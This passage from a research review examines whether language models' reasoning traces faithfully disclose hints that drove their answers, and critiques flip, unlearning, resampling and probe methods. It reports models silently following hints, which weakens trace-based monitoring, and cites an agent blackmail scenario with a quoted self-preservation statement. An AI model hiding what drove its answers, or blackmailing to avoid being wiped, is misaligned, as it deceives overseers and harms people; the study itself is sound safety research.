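| Llama-3.2-3B | Metadata | 253 | 111 of 253 (44%) | 89 of 132 (67%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Black Squares | 212 | 102 of 212 (48%) | 82 of 95 (86%) |
| Llama-3-8B | Professor | 643 | 53 of 118 (45%) | 49 of 58 (84%) |
| Llama-3-8B | Metadata | 1,704 | 71 of 139 (51%) | 40 of 55 (73%) |
| Llama-3-8B | Black Squares | 156 | 8 of 16 (50%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |

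The larger models' pass rates vary more by hint. For Qwen-3-32B, 61% of the traces pass under Black Squares, 27% under Professor and 12% under Metadata. For Llama-3.3-70B, 1 of 659 traces passes under Metadata. In the other 658 cases, the model gave the hinted answer with or without its reasoning, so these traces look like rationalizations of an answer already determined by the tags.

A pass means that the answer depended on the trace, but not necessarily that the hint worked through the trace, because the flip may have been an accident. Suppose the black squares had no influence, and the altered prompt happened to produce different reasoning that ended at the hinted option. Deleting that reasoning would probably bring back the usual answer, so the trace would pass. The flip test would have wrongly labeled the trace unfaithful, but only because there was no influence to report. Accidental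 flips like this may be one reason Black Squares has such high pass rates.

The example traces in the paper also end by naming the chosen option. Deleting such a trace deletes the stated answer too, so a changed answer may only show that the model copies the last line. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a model may react unpredictably to an edited trace that it would never write itself, even if the missing steps had no causal role.

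### Unlearning one step at a time

Deleting a sentence from the trace leaves the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, unchanged. If the deleted sentence links the Hohokam to the mounds, the model may still supply that link from its parameters. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore change the parameters instead of the text.

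Their method splits the trace into sentences and handles each one separately. It trains a copy of the model for five rounds to make the content words of that sentence less probable. A penalty keeps the copy's behavior close to the original on four sentences from other traces. The copy then answers the question without writing a trace. If *M* is the original model, *M*⁽ⁱ⁾ the copy that has unlearned step *i*, and *x*ₕ the hinted question, the score is

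$$F_{\text{unlearn}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M^{(i)}(x_h) \neq M(x_h) \text{ for at least one step } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Both models have to answer without a reasoning trace, because a trace could supply the information that the copy has just unlearned. The test therefore covers only questions that the original model answers the same way with and without a trace. Tutek and colleagues argue that one can assume the same reasoning lies behind both answers only if they match.

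The restriction greatly reduces coverage for Llama-3-8B, mainly because this model often wrote an empty trace, or only end-of-text markers, when the prompt contained a hint. An empty trace counts as an unverbalized flip, although it contains no explanation of the answer. The model's 84% under the Professor hint comes from 58 of 643 traces, and its 73% under Metadata from 55 of 1,704.

The restriction also means that the filler and unlearning tests can't confirm each other. A trace can enter the unlearning test only if the model gives the hinted answer without it, and it passes the filler test only if the model stops giving that answer when three dots replace it. Few traces should meet both conditions, since three dots are almost the same as no trace, and the counts fit this. For gemma, 1,108 traces pass the filler test and 3,155 can enter the unlearning test, a total of 4,263 against 4,570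 unverbalized flips. For Llama-3.2-3B, the total is 302 + 400 = 702 against 745. So nearly every trace that unlearning can score fails the filler test.

The 79% of Llama-3.2-3B's Professor flips that pass at least one test include traces with two different properties. In some, the answer depends on the trace's text. In others, it doesn't, but the answer changes when training suppresses one of the trace's sentences. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also found that faithfulness measured on the text and on the parameters are related but asymmetric, and that training a model to do better on one text-based metric doesn't reliably improve the others.

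Tutek and colleagues compared unlearning with a text-based test, which inserts a mistake into the trace. For Llama-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, unlearning a step changed the answer for 40% of the traces, and inserting a mistake changed it for 16%. They suggest that text-based tests may underestimate faithfulness. But they too kept only questions that the model answers the same way without a trace, and a mistake in the text is least likely to change the answer on those questions.

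### What unlearning an irrelevant sentence does

Tutek and colleagues treat their score as a lower bound on faithfulness because unlearning may fail to remove the relevant knowledge, or the model may have a second route to the same answer. But the score is a lower bound only if the answers change because the copy lost the content of the step, and training can damage a model in other ways.

Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, measured how often that happens. They repeated the procedure without hints, then ran it again with an irrelevant sentence in place of each step. Each replacement came from another trace, was similar in length to the original step, and shared as few content words with it as possible. In a second control, they shuffled the words of each real step, which destroys its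 meaning but keeps its vocabulary.

| Model | Answers changed: real step | Irrelevant sentence | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.6% | 45.6% | 51.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.3% | 22.1% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 22.8% | 20.9% | 20.4% |

Unlearning a sentence unrelated to the question produces about three fifths of the original effect in Llama-3-8B and nearly all of it in the 70B model. On StrategyQA, unlearning irrelevant sentences changed more of the 70B model's answers than unlearning the real steps did (29.7% against 25.0%). The 70B result is weaker evidence because Mitsuhashi and colleagues took the training settings from the 8B model.

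The standard safeguard against such damage is specificity, the share of 20 other questions that the altered copy answers as before. Researchers tune the training to keep this around 95% or higher. But a trace passes if any of its steps changes the answer, so the chance of an accidental pass grows with the number of steps. If each copy changes 3% of unrelated answers, a five-step trace has a chance of 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, of at least one accidental change, assuming the accidents are independent. This helps explain why Mitsuhashi and colleagues found higher scores for longer traces, with the irrelevant and shuffled sentences as well as the real steps.

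The score also depends on how strongly the model is trained. Zaman and Srivastava varied the learning rate for gemma, and on each question set the score rose from 3% at the lowest rate to 100% at the highest, where specificity was below 50%. Even at learning rates that kept specificity above 95%, the score on ARC-Easy rose from 3% to 27%. Tutek and colleagues report a correlation of 0.935 between how strongly a model unlearns a step and how often its answer changes. They read this as a sign that traces are generally faithful, but damage that grows with training would produce the same correlation.

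Mitsuhashi and colleagues caution that subtracting the control may not isolate the effect of the step's content, because some sentences disturb the parameters more than others. Their questions also had no hints, so their numbers don't transfer directly to Zaman and Srivastava's traces. On OpenbookQA with the Professor hint, 32 of Llama-3.2-3B's 34 scorable traces (94%) passed, compared with 70% of the traces in the replication without hints. The problem could be worse with hints because a model that answers (B) only because of the professor may prefer (B) only weakly, so almost any damage to its parameters could return it to (A). Unlearning irrelevant sentences on the hinted questions would test this.

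### Sampling until a trace mentions the hint

Zaman and Srivastava regard a trace as a compressed report that can omit a hint for lack of space. They checked this by drawing more traces instead of allowing longer ones, because models may stop early even when given more room, and forcing them to continue could produce unnatural text.

For each hinted question, the model writes 128 traces with random sampling. Let *n* be the number that end at the hinted answer and *c* the number of those that verbalize the hint. Then

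$$\text{faithful@}k = \text{average over questions of}\;\left[\,1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that none of *k* traces drawn from the *n* verbalizes the hint, so the bracket is the chance that at least one does. If one of four traces verbalizes the hint, three of the six possible pairs exclude that trace, so faithful@2 is 0.5.

Under the Professor hint, gemma reaches nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the two small Llama models stay below 0.5. Llama-3.3-70B exceeds 0.8 by *k* = 32. Under Metadata and Black Squares, the small models' curves hardly rise, except for Llama-3.2-3B on StrategyQA. Qwen-3-32B rises under all three hints. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

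They also discuss the objection that faithful@k picks out lucky samples, and reply that its steady rise fits incomplete reporting but not random faithfulness. But faithful@k can't fall as *k* grows, whatever the cause, because more draws only add chances to find a verbalizing trace.

Their better reply is that luck should produce similar growth under every hint, whereas the real curves are steep for Professor and flat for the others. But the growth that luck produces depends heavily on the starting rate. If every trace verbalizes the hint independently with probability *q*, the chance of at least one in *k* is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. In the single-trace runs, gemma verbalized the Professor hint in 17% to 20% of its flips, depending on the question set, which gives about 96% at *k* = 16. The same calculation gives 29% for Llama-3.2-3B and 41% for Llama-3-8B. For gemma under Metadata, where the starting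 rate is about 0.5%, it gives 8%. These predictions are close to both the steep and the flat curves, so the curves can't rule out luck, though this doesn't show that luck is the right explanation. The figures are rough, since the single-trace runs didn't use random sampling and some of the rates are based on a handful of traces.

The judge's errors make the Professor curves harder to trust. The judge wrongly accepted 9 of the 84 traces that did not verbalize the hint. If these errors were random, it would wrongly accept at least one of 16 such traces 84% of the time. The flat curves show that its errors can't be this common under every hint. They are probably concentrated in traces that mention the professor without crediting the suggestion, which would inflate the curves that rise most. The rerun on traces without hint words doesn't resolve this, because it covered only the filler and unlearning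 tests.

Even with a perfect judge, faithful@k would describe the question and hint rather than the particular trace that omitted the hint. Drawing 16 traces doesn't make any of them longer, so it doesn't test whether a tight token limit caused the omission. If one of the 16 acknowledges the professor's influence, that shows the model can report it, but the other 15 still don't, and a user normally sees only one trace.

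### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis separates a hint's direct effect from its indirect effect, which passes through the trace, by combining each version of the question with each version of the trace. Let *x* be the plain question and *c* the trace that the model wrote for it, and let *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ be the hinted question and its trace. If *p*ₕ is the probability of the hinted answer, then

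$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\,]$$

$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\,]$$

NDE is the natural direct effect, NIE is the natural indirect effect, and 𝔼 is the average over questions. The direct effect is the effect of adding the hint while keeping the original trace. The indirect effect is the effect of swapping in the trace that the model wrote with the hint present, while leaving the hint itself out.

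Suppose the temple-mound question gives these probabilities for (B):

| | Original trace | Hinted trace |
|---|---|---|
| No professor in the prompt | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Professor in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The direct effect is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, and the indirect effect is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. The total effect is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, which is 0.05 more than the sum of the two. This 0.05 is the interaction, the additional effect when the professor and the hinted trace appear together. Measuring the trace's contribution with the professor already in the prompt would give 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 instead of 0.35, because it would include the interaction.

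Zaman and Srivastava ran this analysis on traces without hint words, so the judge's errors don't affect it. The two effects are often similar in size under the Professor hint, though the direct effect is larger for gemma on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy, and the indirect effect is larger for Llama-3-8B on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA. The direct effect usually dominates under Metadata, and the indirect effect does under Black Squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the Metadata tags make the reasoning unnecessary because they contain the answer, while the squares are subtle enough to influence the answer through the reasoning. That fits the filler results for Llama-3.3-70B, where almost no answer under Metadata depended on the trace.

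These traces also make the hinted answer more likely in part because they contain it. A trace that ends with the answer (B) would probably raise the probability of (B) even if the earlier sentences had no effect on the model. Macar and colleagues avoid this problem by transplanting only the beginning of a trace.

An indirect effect above zero also needs to be compared with a placebo. The hinted option is never the model's original choice, so its probability with the original trace tends to be low. Any change to the prompt can produce a new trace, which can raise that probability more than it can lower it. A neutral sentence would therefore probably have a small positive indirect effect too. The comparison matters most for Black Squares on ARC-Easy, where the flips are hardly more frequent than chance changes.

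Qwen-3-32B has negative indirect effects under Metadata on both question sets, meaning that without the tags in the prompt, the hinted trace makes the hinted answer less likely than the original trace does. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the trace plays a suppressive role. The trace may support the model's own answer, which the tags then override. The filler test is compatible with this on StrategyQA, where none of Qwen's 160 usable Metadata traces passed. If so, the reasoning contradicts the answer, which is a worse failure than leaving out a hint.

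Zaman and Srivastava also measured both effects on the combined probability of the other options. The indirect effect exceeds the direct effect in more cases for these options than for the hinted one, and they conclude that silent traces also work by suppressing alternatives. If the options shared all of the probability, any gain for the hinted option would be an equal loss for the others, and the two comparisons would give the same result. The difference must therefore involve tokens that aren't answer options, and it may partly reflect how likely the model is to answer with a letter at all.

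They also used the logit lens, which maps a model's intermediate activations to the words they most strongly predict. In traces that never mention the hint, the lens showed words such as "professor" near the word "answer", at transitions such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. This suggests that the hint remains active while the model writes the trace. But the analysis starts from positions where a hint word ranks among the top five, so it can't measure how common this is, and Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that it doesn't establish a causal role.

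### Dependence without disclosure

An indirect effect is evidence only that the answer depends on the reasoning trace. One of the paper's examples asks what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, the model reasons that the path must be complete and correctly answers "closed". With tags that point to "open", it reasons that the path must be unobstructed and therefore open. If pasting this trace under the question without the tags raises the probability of "open", the bad argument helped to produce the answer. A larger effect would mean that the answer depends more on the trace, but a reader still couldn't tell from the trace that the tags prompted the argument.

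Whether such a trace counts as faithful depends partly on the definition. Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful only if its steps matter to the answer, the answer depends on the reasoning, the trace discloses all critical causes, and the reasoning is sound. A trace that doesn't mention the hint but carries an indirect effect from it can meet the dependence requirement, but it fails the disclosure requirement if the hint was critical. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) also treats completeness as part of faithfulness. In one of its experiments, a model trained on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time learned to follow wrong hints too, but rarely mentioned them. The paper calls this a completeness failure. Zaman and Srivastava use "faithful" more narrowly, to mean that the trace's contents match the computation behind the answer.

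In a one-sentence reply, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but say that any notable amount of it is still a dangerous risk. This is fair for monitoring, because someone who reads traces to find out what influenced a model needs to see the influence. It doesn't answer the objection to the measurement, which is that a flip test can't show that the reasoning played no part in the answer when a trace doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava make this limited point when they write that missing hint words alone don't prove unfaithfulness. Their data support it, but not the stronger claim that tight token limits explain many of the omissions.

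Zaman and Srivastava also leave open what kind of incompleteness they found. A model might follow a single line of reasoning that uses the hint but fail to mention the hint. Or it might follow several lines at once, only one of which uses the hint, and write down a different one. Faithful@k can't tell these cases apart, because more samples could bring out the hint in either. Zaman and Srivastava say that telling them apart would require controlled settings in which the experimenter already knows which lines of reasoning are active.

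## Resampling shows hints acting through many small steps

The direct and indirect effects that Zaman and Srivastava report are averages over questions, so they can't show where in a trace a hint acts. Macar and colleagues studied individual traces by pasting increasingly long beginnings of a silent trace under the same question without the hint. The hinted answer usually became more likely gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. They call this "nudged reasoning". On their account, the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back and check, which together change the answer.

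### The transplant experiment

The model was DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, which DeepSeek distilled by training a smaller existing model to imitate the outputs of the much larger R1. The questions and professor hints came from Chua and Evans, and every hint pointed to a wrong option. The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without. Macar and colleagues kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each, they hand-picked one trace that ended at the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

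They then transplanted each trace sentence by sentence, with 100 continuations from every cut. If *x* is the question without the hint, *h* the hinted option and *s*₁ to *s*ᵢ the first *i* sentences of the trace, the result is a curve:

$$C(i) = P(\text{final answer} = h \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_i)$$

*C*(0) is how often the model picks the hinted option with no trace pasted in. In the released data for 28 questions, this averages 30.3%, and it rises to 99.3% when the whole trace is pasted in, according to *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, a replication on a personal blog.

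Macar and colleagues also found that, across all their traces, "Wait" appears 30% less often when the prompt contains a hint. The word usually opens a sentence in which the model reconsiders something, so hints seem to make reconsidering less likely. Similarly, Cornish and Rogers found that R1 rechecked its answers less often after a helpful hint. Shorter traces could also explain some of the drop if the count is per trace.

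### Why the curves have to rise

All 40 traces end at the hinted option, so the last point of each curve will be close to 100% whatever the hint did. The average curve also has to climb on the way there. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) defines a quantity that helps to explain this, the "verdict", which is the probability of a given final outcome if the model continues from the text so far. Let Φᵢ be the verdict for the hinted answer after *i* sentences, and consider traces that the model wrote without any hint. Averaged over all of these traces, Φᵢ stays at its starting value Φ₀, because the rises in some traces cancel the falls in others. Averaged over only the traces that end at *h*, it is

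$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi_i \mid \text{final answer} = h] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Phi_i^2]}{\Phi_0}$$

As the text gets longer, the values of Φᵢ spread out toward 0 and 1, so their mean square increases and the curve rises to 1. Suppose the model answers (B) on the temple-mound question in 30 of 100 runs without the professor. The average curve for those 30 traces would climb from 30% to 100%, although no hint was involved.

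The blog replication includes a control that supports the same conclusion. Its author pasted the 14B model's traces into two smaller models, using both hinted traces that ended at the wrong option and unhinted traces that ended at the correct one.

| Model that continues the trace | Pasted trace | Answer counted | With no trace | With the whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Hinted | Hinted option | 29.6% | 92.5% |
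| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Unhinted | Correct option | 33.4% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Hinted | Hinted option | 29.9% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Unhinted | Correct option | 36.4% | 84.1% |

Traces generated with a hint move both models about as far as traces generated without one. Qwen3 resists some hinted traces, but mainly on questions where it already favored the correct answer. It also resists correct traces on questions where it already favored the hinted answer. The control doesn't cover the 14B model, which is the one that matters for the original claim.

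One could isolate the hint's contribution by transplanting all the hinted traces for a question, including those that end at other options. If the hint had no effect on the text, their average curve would stay flat, so any rise would be the hint's indirect effect. This rise would be much smaller than the published one. For example, if the hint moves the answer rate from 30% to 45%, the average curve should end near 45%.

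Some of the individual traces may also not show the hint's influence. By the bound derived earlier for flips, a hint that raises the rate from 30% to 45% must account for at least (0.45 − 0.30) / 0.45, or a third, of the hinted answers, but the model might have given the rest without it. The selection of questions is a smaller problem. With 100 runs on each side and a true rate of 30% in both, chance alone produces a difference above 10 points about one time in twenty. The blog's author also found that the 47 problems in the source file cover only 38 different questions.

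Macar and colleagues chose only traces labeled as positive cases, so resampling had almost no opportunity to contradict that label. Calculating an agreement statistic between the measures would also require traces on which the hint had no effect.

### Gradual curves and sudden commitments

Selection forces the curves to rise, but the rise could be sudden. A trace could stay at 30% for fifteen sentences and then jump to 95%. In slides for ICLR 2026, the machine learning conference that published the paper, Macar and colleagues describe the rise as having "no single pivot point". With 100 continuations per point, the difference between neighboring points near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the curves can't distinguish steps smaller than about 14 percentage points from noise. A jump of 60 percentage points would be clearly visible, so its absence in most traces is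 evidence that the text builds support for the hinted answer in stages.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) seems to find the opposite. On four reasoning benchmarks, the probability of the final answer becomes nearly fixed after a sharp transition, often at a single step, and in some configurations up to 87% of the reasoning tokens come after it. But that study stops the model at each step and makes it answer immediately, whereas Macar and colleagues let it finish reasoning. Halfway through the silent trace, a model forced to answer might still choose (A), although it would end at (B) in 60% of runs if it continued. The probability of an answer can therefore jump when the model is forced to answer but rise slowly under resampling.

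The choice between forcing answers and resampling also affects which sentences look important. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared them on 20 traces from ten hard math problems. Forced answers gave the most weight to sentences that carry out calculations. Resampling gave more weight to sentences that set a plan or express doubt, because a calculation the model was going to do anyway changes its current answer but hardly affects its final one.

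### Twenty sentences that each add three points

Bogdan and colleagues score a single sentence in three steps, and Macar and colleagues adopt the method. They generate 100 continuations from just before the sentence and 100 from just after it. From the first set they drop the continuations that open with a sentence of similar meaning, since those don't show what happens without it. Then they compare the two distributions of final answers:

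$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

Here *A* is the final answer with sentence *Sᵢ* in place, *A′* is the final answer after resampling, and *Tᵢ* is the sentence the model wrote instead. The sign ≉ means that the two sentences are less similar than the median pair, as measured by an embedding model, which turns sentences into numbers that reflect their meaning. *D*ₖₗ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and increases as they differ more.

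A score of this sort can miss a hint that works through many small effects. Suppose each of twenty sentences raises the rate of the hinted answer by 3 points, moving it from 20% to 80% in total. If a sentence counts as influential only when it moves the rate by at least 10 points, none of the twenty qualifies. A flip test would easily detect the effect. If hinted runs give the hinted answer 80% of the time and unhinted runs 20%, flips to the hinted answer appear in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs, compared with 16% if the hint did nothing.

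Adding up the sentence scores doesn't solve the problem. Each 3-point step has a divergence of about 0.002, so the twenty steps sum to about 0.04, while the whole passage scores 0.83. For small changes, the divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the change, so a shift spread over many sentences almost disappears from the sum. The divergence also has no sign, so a sentence that favors (B) and one that opposes it can get the same score. Detecting a single 3-point step near 50% at two standard errors would also take more than 2,000 continuations on each side. The transplant curve avoids most of these problems because it compares the whole beginning of a trace with no trace.

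Strict labeling rules can exclude the same cases. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, argue that labels should be based on many resamples, because a single run can't reveal a tendency in a random process. For one of their test sets, they keep a partial trace only if at least 45 of 50 continuations agree. Such a rule would exclude a question on which the hint raises an answer's frequency from 20% to 80%, because agreement under either prompt is at most 80%, below the required 90%.

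### Content that comes back

Removing a sentence often has little effect because the model writes it again. If the experimenter cuts the silent trace just before it links the Hohokam to the mounds, the model may make the same link two sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience. They cut the trace before the sentence, let the model continue, and look for the closest match in the new text. If the match is close enough, they cut there and resample again. The resilience score is the number of rounds the content survives.

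They also recompute importance using only continuations in which the content never returns:

$$\text{importance++}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i: T_j \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

Macar and colleagues tested this on four reasoning models in a blackmail scenario. The model plays an email agent that learns that there is a plan to wipe it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The ordinary importance score was about the same for all types of sentence, but with the new score, sentences that form a plan stood out. Statements about survival, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four rounds and scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. Macar and colleagues think these statements are mostly rationalizations, though they call this a null finding and not definitive evidence.

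Those values are close to the 0.002 for a single 3-point nudge in the example above. Many sentences can therefore each have a low score and still have a noticeable effect together, at least when the outcome is initially uncertain.

The revised score may also err in the other direction, because it selects continuations by what happens later in them. Runs on the temple-mound question that never link the Hohokam to the mounds are probably runs in which the model was already likely to answer (A). Comparing them with the rest would make the link look important even if it did not cause the model to choose (B).

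The same redundancy affects tests that delete a step and leave the rest of the trace in place. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) altered single steps in four ways and found that the outcomes were highly correlated. The paper attributes this to the model's ability to recover the correct answer from the remaining steps.

### Sentences the model would not have written

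Macar and colleagues also tested whether it matters where an inserted sentence comes from. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, they inserted sentences that express doubt, raise ethical concerns or suggest alternatives. Some were handwritten or taken from other traces. For others, called "on-policy", the researchers resampled the model's continuations at that point and kept those with the intended meaning. The handwritten sentences barely changed how often the model resorted to blackmail, while some kinds of on-policy sentences reduced blackmail by up to 100%.

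A second comparison covers what happens immediately after the insertion. The table includes a repetition on math problems.

| Setting | Handwritten: no effect | Resampled: no effect | Handwritten: plan changes | Resampled: plan changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5% | 11.4% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 7.1% | 78.5% | 87.4% |
| Math | 9.2% | 32.3% | 64.7% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten and resampled sentences change the immediate plan almost equally often, so the large difference in outcomes must arise later. The model may return to its old plan after a handwritten sentence. The resampled sentences may also be more specific. One of them, "However, that's speculative", refers to the idea just before it, whereas the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything. On math problems, the model ignored resampled sentences more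 often than handwritten ones, so on-policy text isn't always more effective.

The transplant experiment has a version of this problem, since a hinted trace under an unhinted question is text from a different context. If the model treats it as foreign, the curves understate the hint's influence. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) shows how a control could help. It pairs the prompt for one decision with part of the reasoning for another, in 396 pairs where the two lead to the same action and 396 where they lead to different ones. With about 90% of the reasoning in place, the model's preferred action matched the reasoning in 98.5% of the same-action pairs and 68.9% of the different-action pairs. The model usually followed the reasoning, but the prompt still affected its choice. For hints, the equivalent control would keep the professor's sentence in the prompt while the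 model continues each partial trace. The gap between the two curves would show how much the hint still adds after that point.

### A cue without a target answer

Macar and colleagues also tested a cue other than a hint, the candidate's name on a resume. They gave Qwen3-8B resumes for a mid-level IT job and asked whether to invite the candidate to an interview. The names suggested a Black or White man or woman, and the rest of the resume stayed the same. The researchers chose eight resumes on which the model's answers varied. On average, it answered yes 46.3% of the time.

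A flip test on single pairs would be useless here. At 46.3% yes, two runs with the same name disagree 2 × 0.463 × 0.537 = 50% of the time. Macar and colleagues instead generated 500 traces for each resume and name, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters per resume. The effect of a cluster *C* is the average change in the probability of a yes when the model writes one of its sentences:

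$$\text{Effect}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{s_i \in C}\left[\,p(\text{yes} \mid s_1, \ldots, s_i) - p(\text{yes} \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})\,\right]$$

Most effects are small. Even among the strongest sentences for each resume, few move the answer by more than 4 points. The largest increase, 7.5 points, comes from "But the question is whether he should be interviewed", which seems to work by distinguishing an interview from a job offer. The general descriptions of these effects may not fit every sentence. Macar and colleagues write that calling a candidate overqualified encourages a no, but "So maybe he's overqualified" is among the five most favorable sentences for four of the eight resumes.

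Sentences that favor an interview appear somewhat more often for Black women than for White men, which matches the direction of the bias in the decisions. The correlation between a sentence cluster's effect and the difference in how often it appears is 0.25. This correlation supports the nudging account but explains only about 6% of the variation between clusters.

Macar and colleagues also report that the sentences account for 77.5% of the effect of ethnicity and gender on average. They calculated this by regressing the decisions on which sentences appear, without resampling, and the result was significant for five of the eight resumes. This is weaker evidence of causation than resampling provides. As they point out, "Therefore, the answer is no" appears with a "no" decision 99% of the time but has almost no effect on it, and a regression can't distinguish such a sentence from a real cause.

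### Nudged along the way or decided at the start

A transplant curve can be gradual even if the hinted model settled on (B) as soon as it read the professor's sentence. The model could then have written a case for (B) one argument at a time, and pasting that case under the plain question would move an unhinted model toward (B) step by step. Macar and colleagues accept that the traces are partly after-the-fact reasoning, but regard them as genuine reasoning with a bias, partly because hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time. That failure rate shows that hints are usually weak, but it gives little information about the runs in which they succeed.

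To separate the two accounts, researchers must leave the hint in the prompt and ask the model for its answer before it finishes reasoning. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) does this every 30 tokens, and notes that the curve measures how early the model commits when a shortcut is available, not whether the partial trace contains the answer. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method on eight models with professor and metadata hints. After each step, the researchers recorded the probability of the model's eventual answer among the options. GPT-4.1 separately judged whether the trace credited the hint.

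In two distilled models, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probability of the hinted answer often rose during the trace in much the same way whether or not the trace credited the hint. In the reasoning models QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, that probability was generally high from the start and stayed high, even when the trace credited the hint. Readers therefore can't tell from verbalization whether the trace moved the answer. Disclosure was also inconsistent within one type of model. After correction for chance, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B credited the professor in 42% to 46% of its switches but the metadata tags in at most 2%.

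These results limit how widely the nudging account applies. Macar and colleagues ran the transplant on a distilled model, the type whose answers depend most on the trace. In Lewis-Lim and colleagues' tests without hints, distilled models changed their initial answer in 65% of cases, compared with 24% for the reasoning models. Flat curves in QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B fit better with a hint that settles the answer before the trace begins. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) also reports that models often reason after the fact on its tasks, based on how little their answers depend on the trace.

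The rising curves in distilled models may partly be an artifact of forcing an early answer. On CSQA, a set of five-option commonsense questions, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 19% without a trace, which is no better than guessing, and 86% with one. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size, scored 87% without a trace. The distilled model probably knew many of the answers but couldn't give them in that format. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 20% without a trace, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues use its CSQA curves as their main example of an unfaithful trace that guides the answer. A low starting probability in those curves doesn't show that the model was undecided. The increase also often comes at the last step, where many traces state their conclusion. Running the transplant on QwQ-32B both with and without the hint would show whether its traces contain a gradual argument for an answer that the model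 had already chosen.

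## Probes trained to recognize hint-driven answers

If a hint settles the answer before the trace begins, the model's activations at that point may already show it. Mirtaheri and Belkin tested this in three open-weight models: Qwen-3-8B in its reasoning mode, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Before a model had written a word, their probes predicted whether it would switch to the hinted option, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82. After the trace, the probes did better than a language model that judged the full text. But all the labels came from flip tests, so these results can't confirm that the flip test is accurate.

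### Five prompts for every question

Mirtaheri and Belkin hint at every option. The temple-mound question would give one prompt without a hint and four with hints, in which an expert backs (A), (B), (C) or (D). If the model answers (A) without a hint, the prompt that backs (A) will nearly always produce an aligned response. The other three produce motivated responses when the model switches to the hinted option and resistant ones when it stays with (A). Switches to an option other than the hinted one are uncommon. By the reasoning behind Anthropic's chance correction, their rarity suggests that few of the switches to wrong options are accidents.

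The questions come from MMLU, ARC-Challenge, CSQA and AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. Besides the expert's opinion, the hints are XML tags and a planted earlier reply in which the model seems to have already chosen the option. Motivated responses are most common with the planted reply and least common with the tags. No question appears in both the training and the test set. Each combination of model, question set and hint gets its own probe, so the results don't show whether a probe trained on one hint would work on another.

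The filter drops every response whose trace contains "hint", "expert" or "metadata". GPT-5-nano checked a subset, and nearly all the mentions it found contained one of these words. The filter is broader than the definition of verbalization, since it also drops responses whose trace mentions the expert only to disagree. It doesn't apply to the planted reply, so some of those traces may refer to that reply openly. The filter also makes the test of predictions made before the trace less like real use. Nobody can know in advance whether a trace will mention the hint, so a probe would also have to be run on the kinds of responses that this test left out.

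The probe itself is a Recursive Feature Machine, a nonlinear method that scores a new activation vector by comparing it with the training vectors. If the most similar ones are mostly motivated, the score is high. The similarity of two vectors *x* and *x′* is

$$K_M(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sqrt{(x-x')^{\top}M\,(x-x')}\right)$$

where *L* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the matrix *M* sets how much each direction in the activations counts. After each round of fitting, the method checks which directions affect the prediction most, gives them more weight in *M*, and fits again. Ten rounds of this usually beat a linear probe, which simply adds up the activations with fixed weights. Linear probes did better for Llama after the trace.

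### Recovering the hint and predicting the flip

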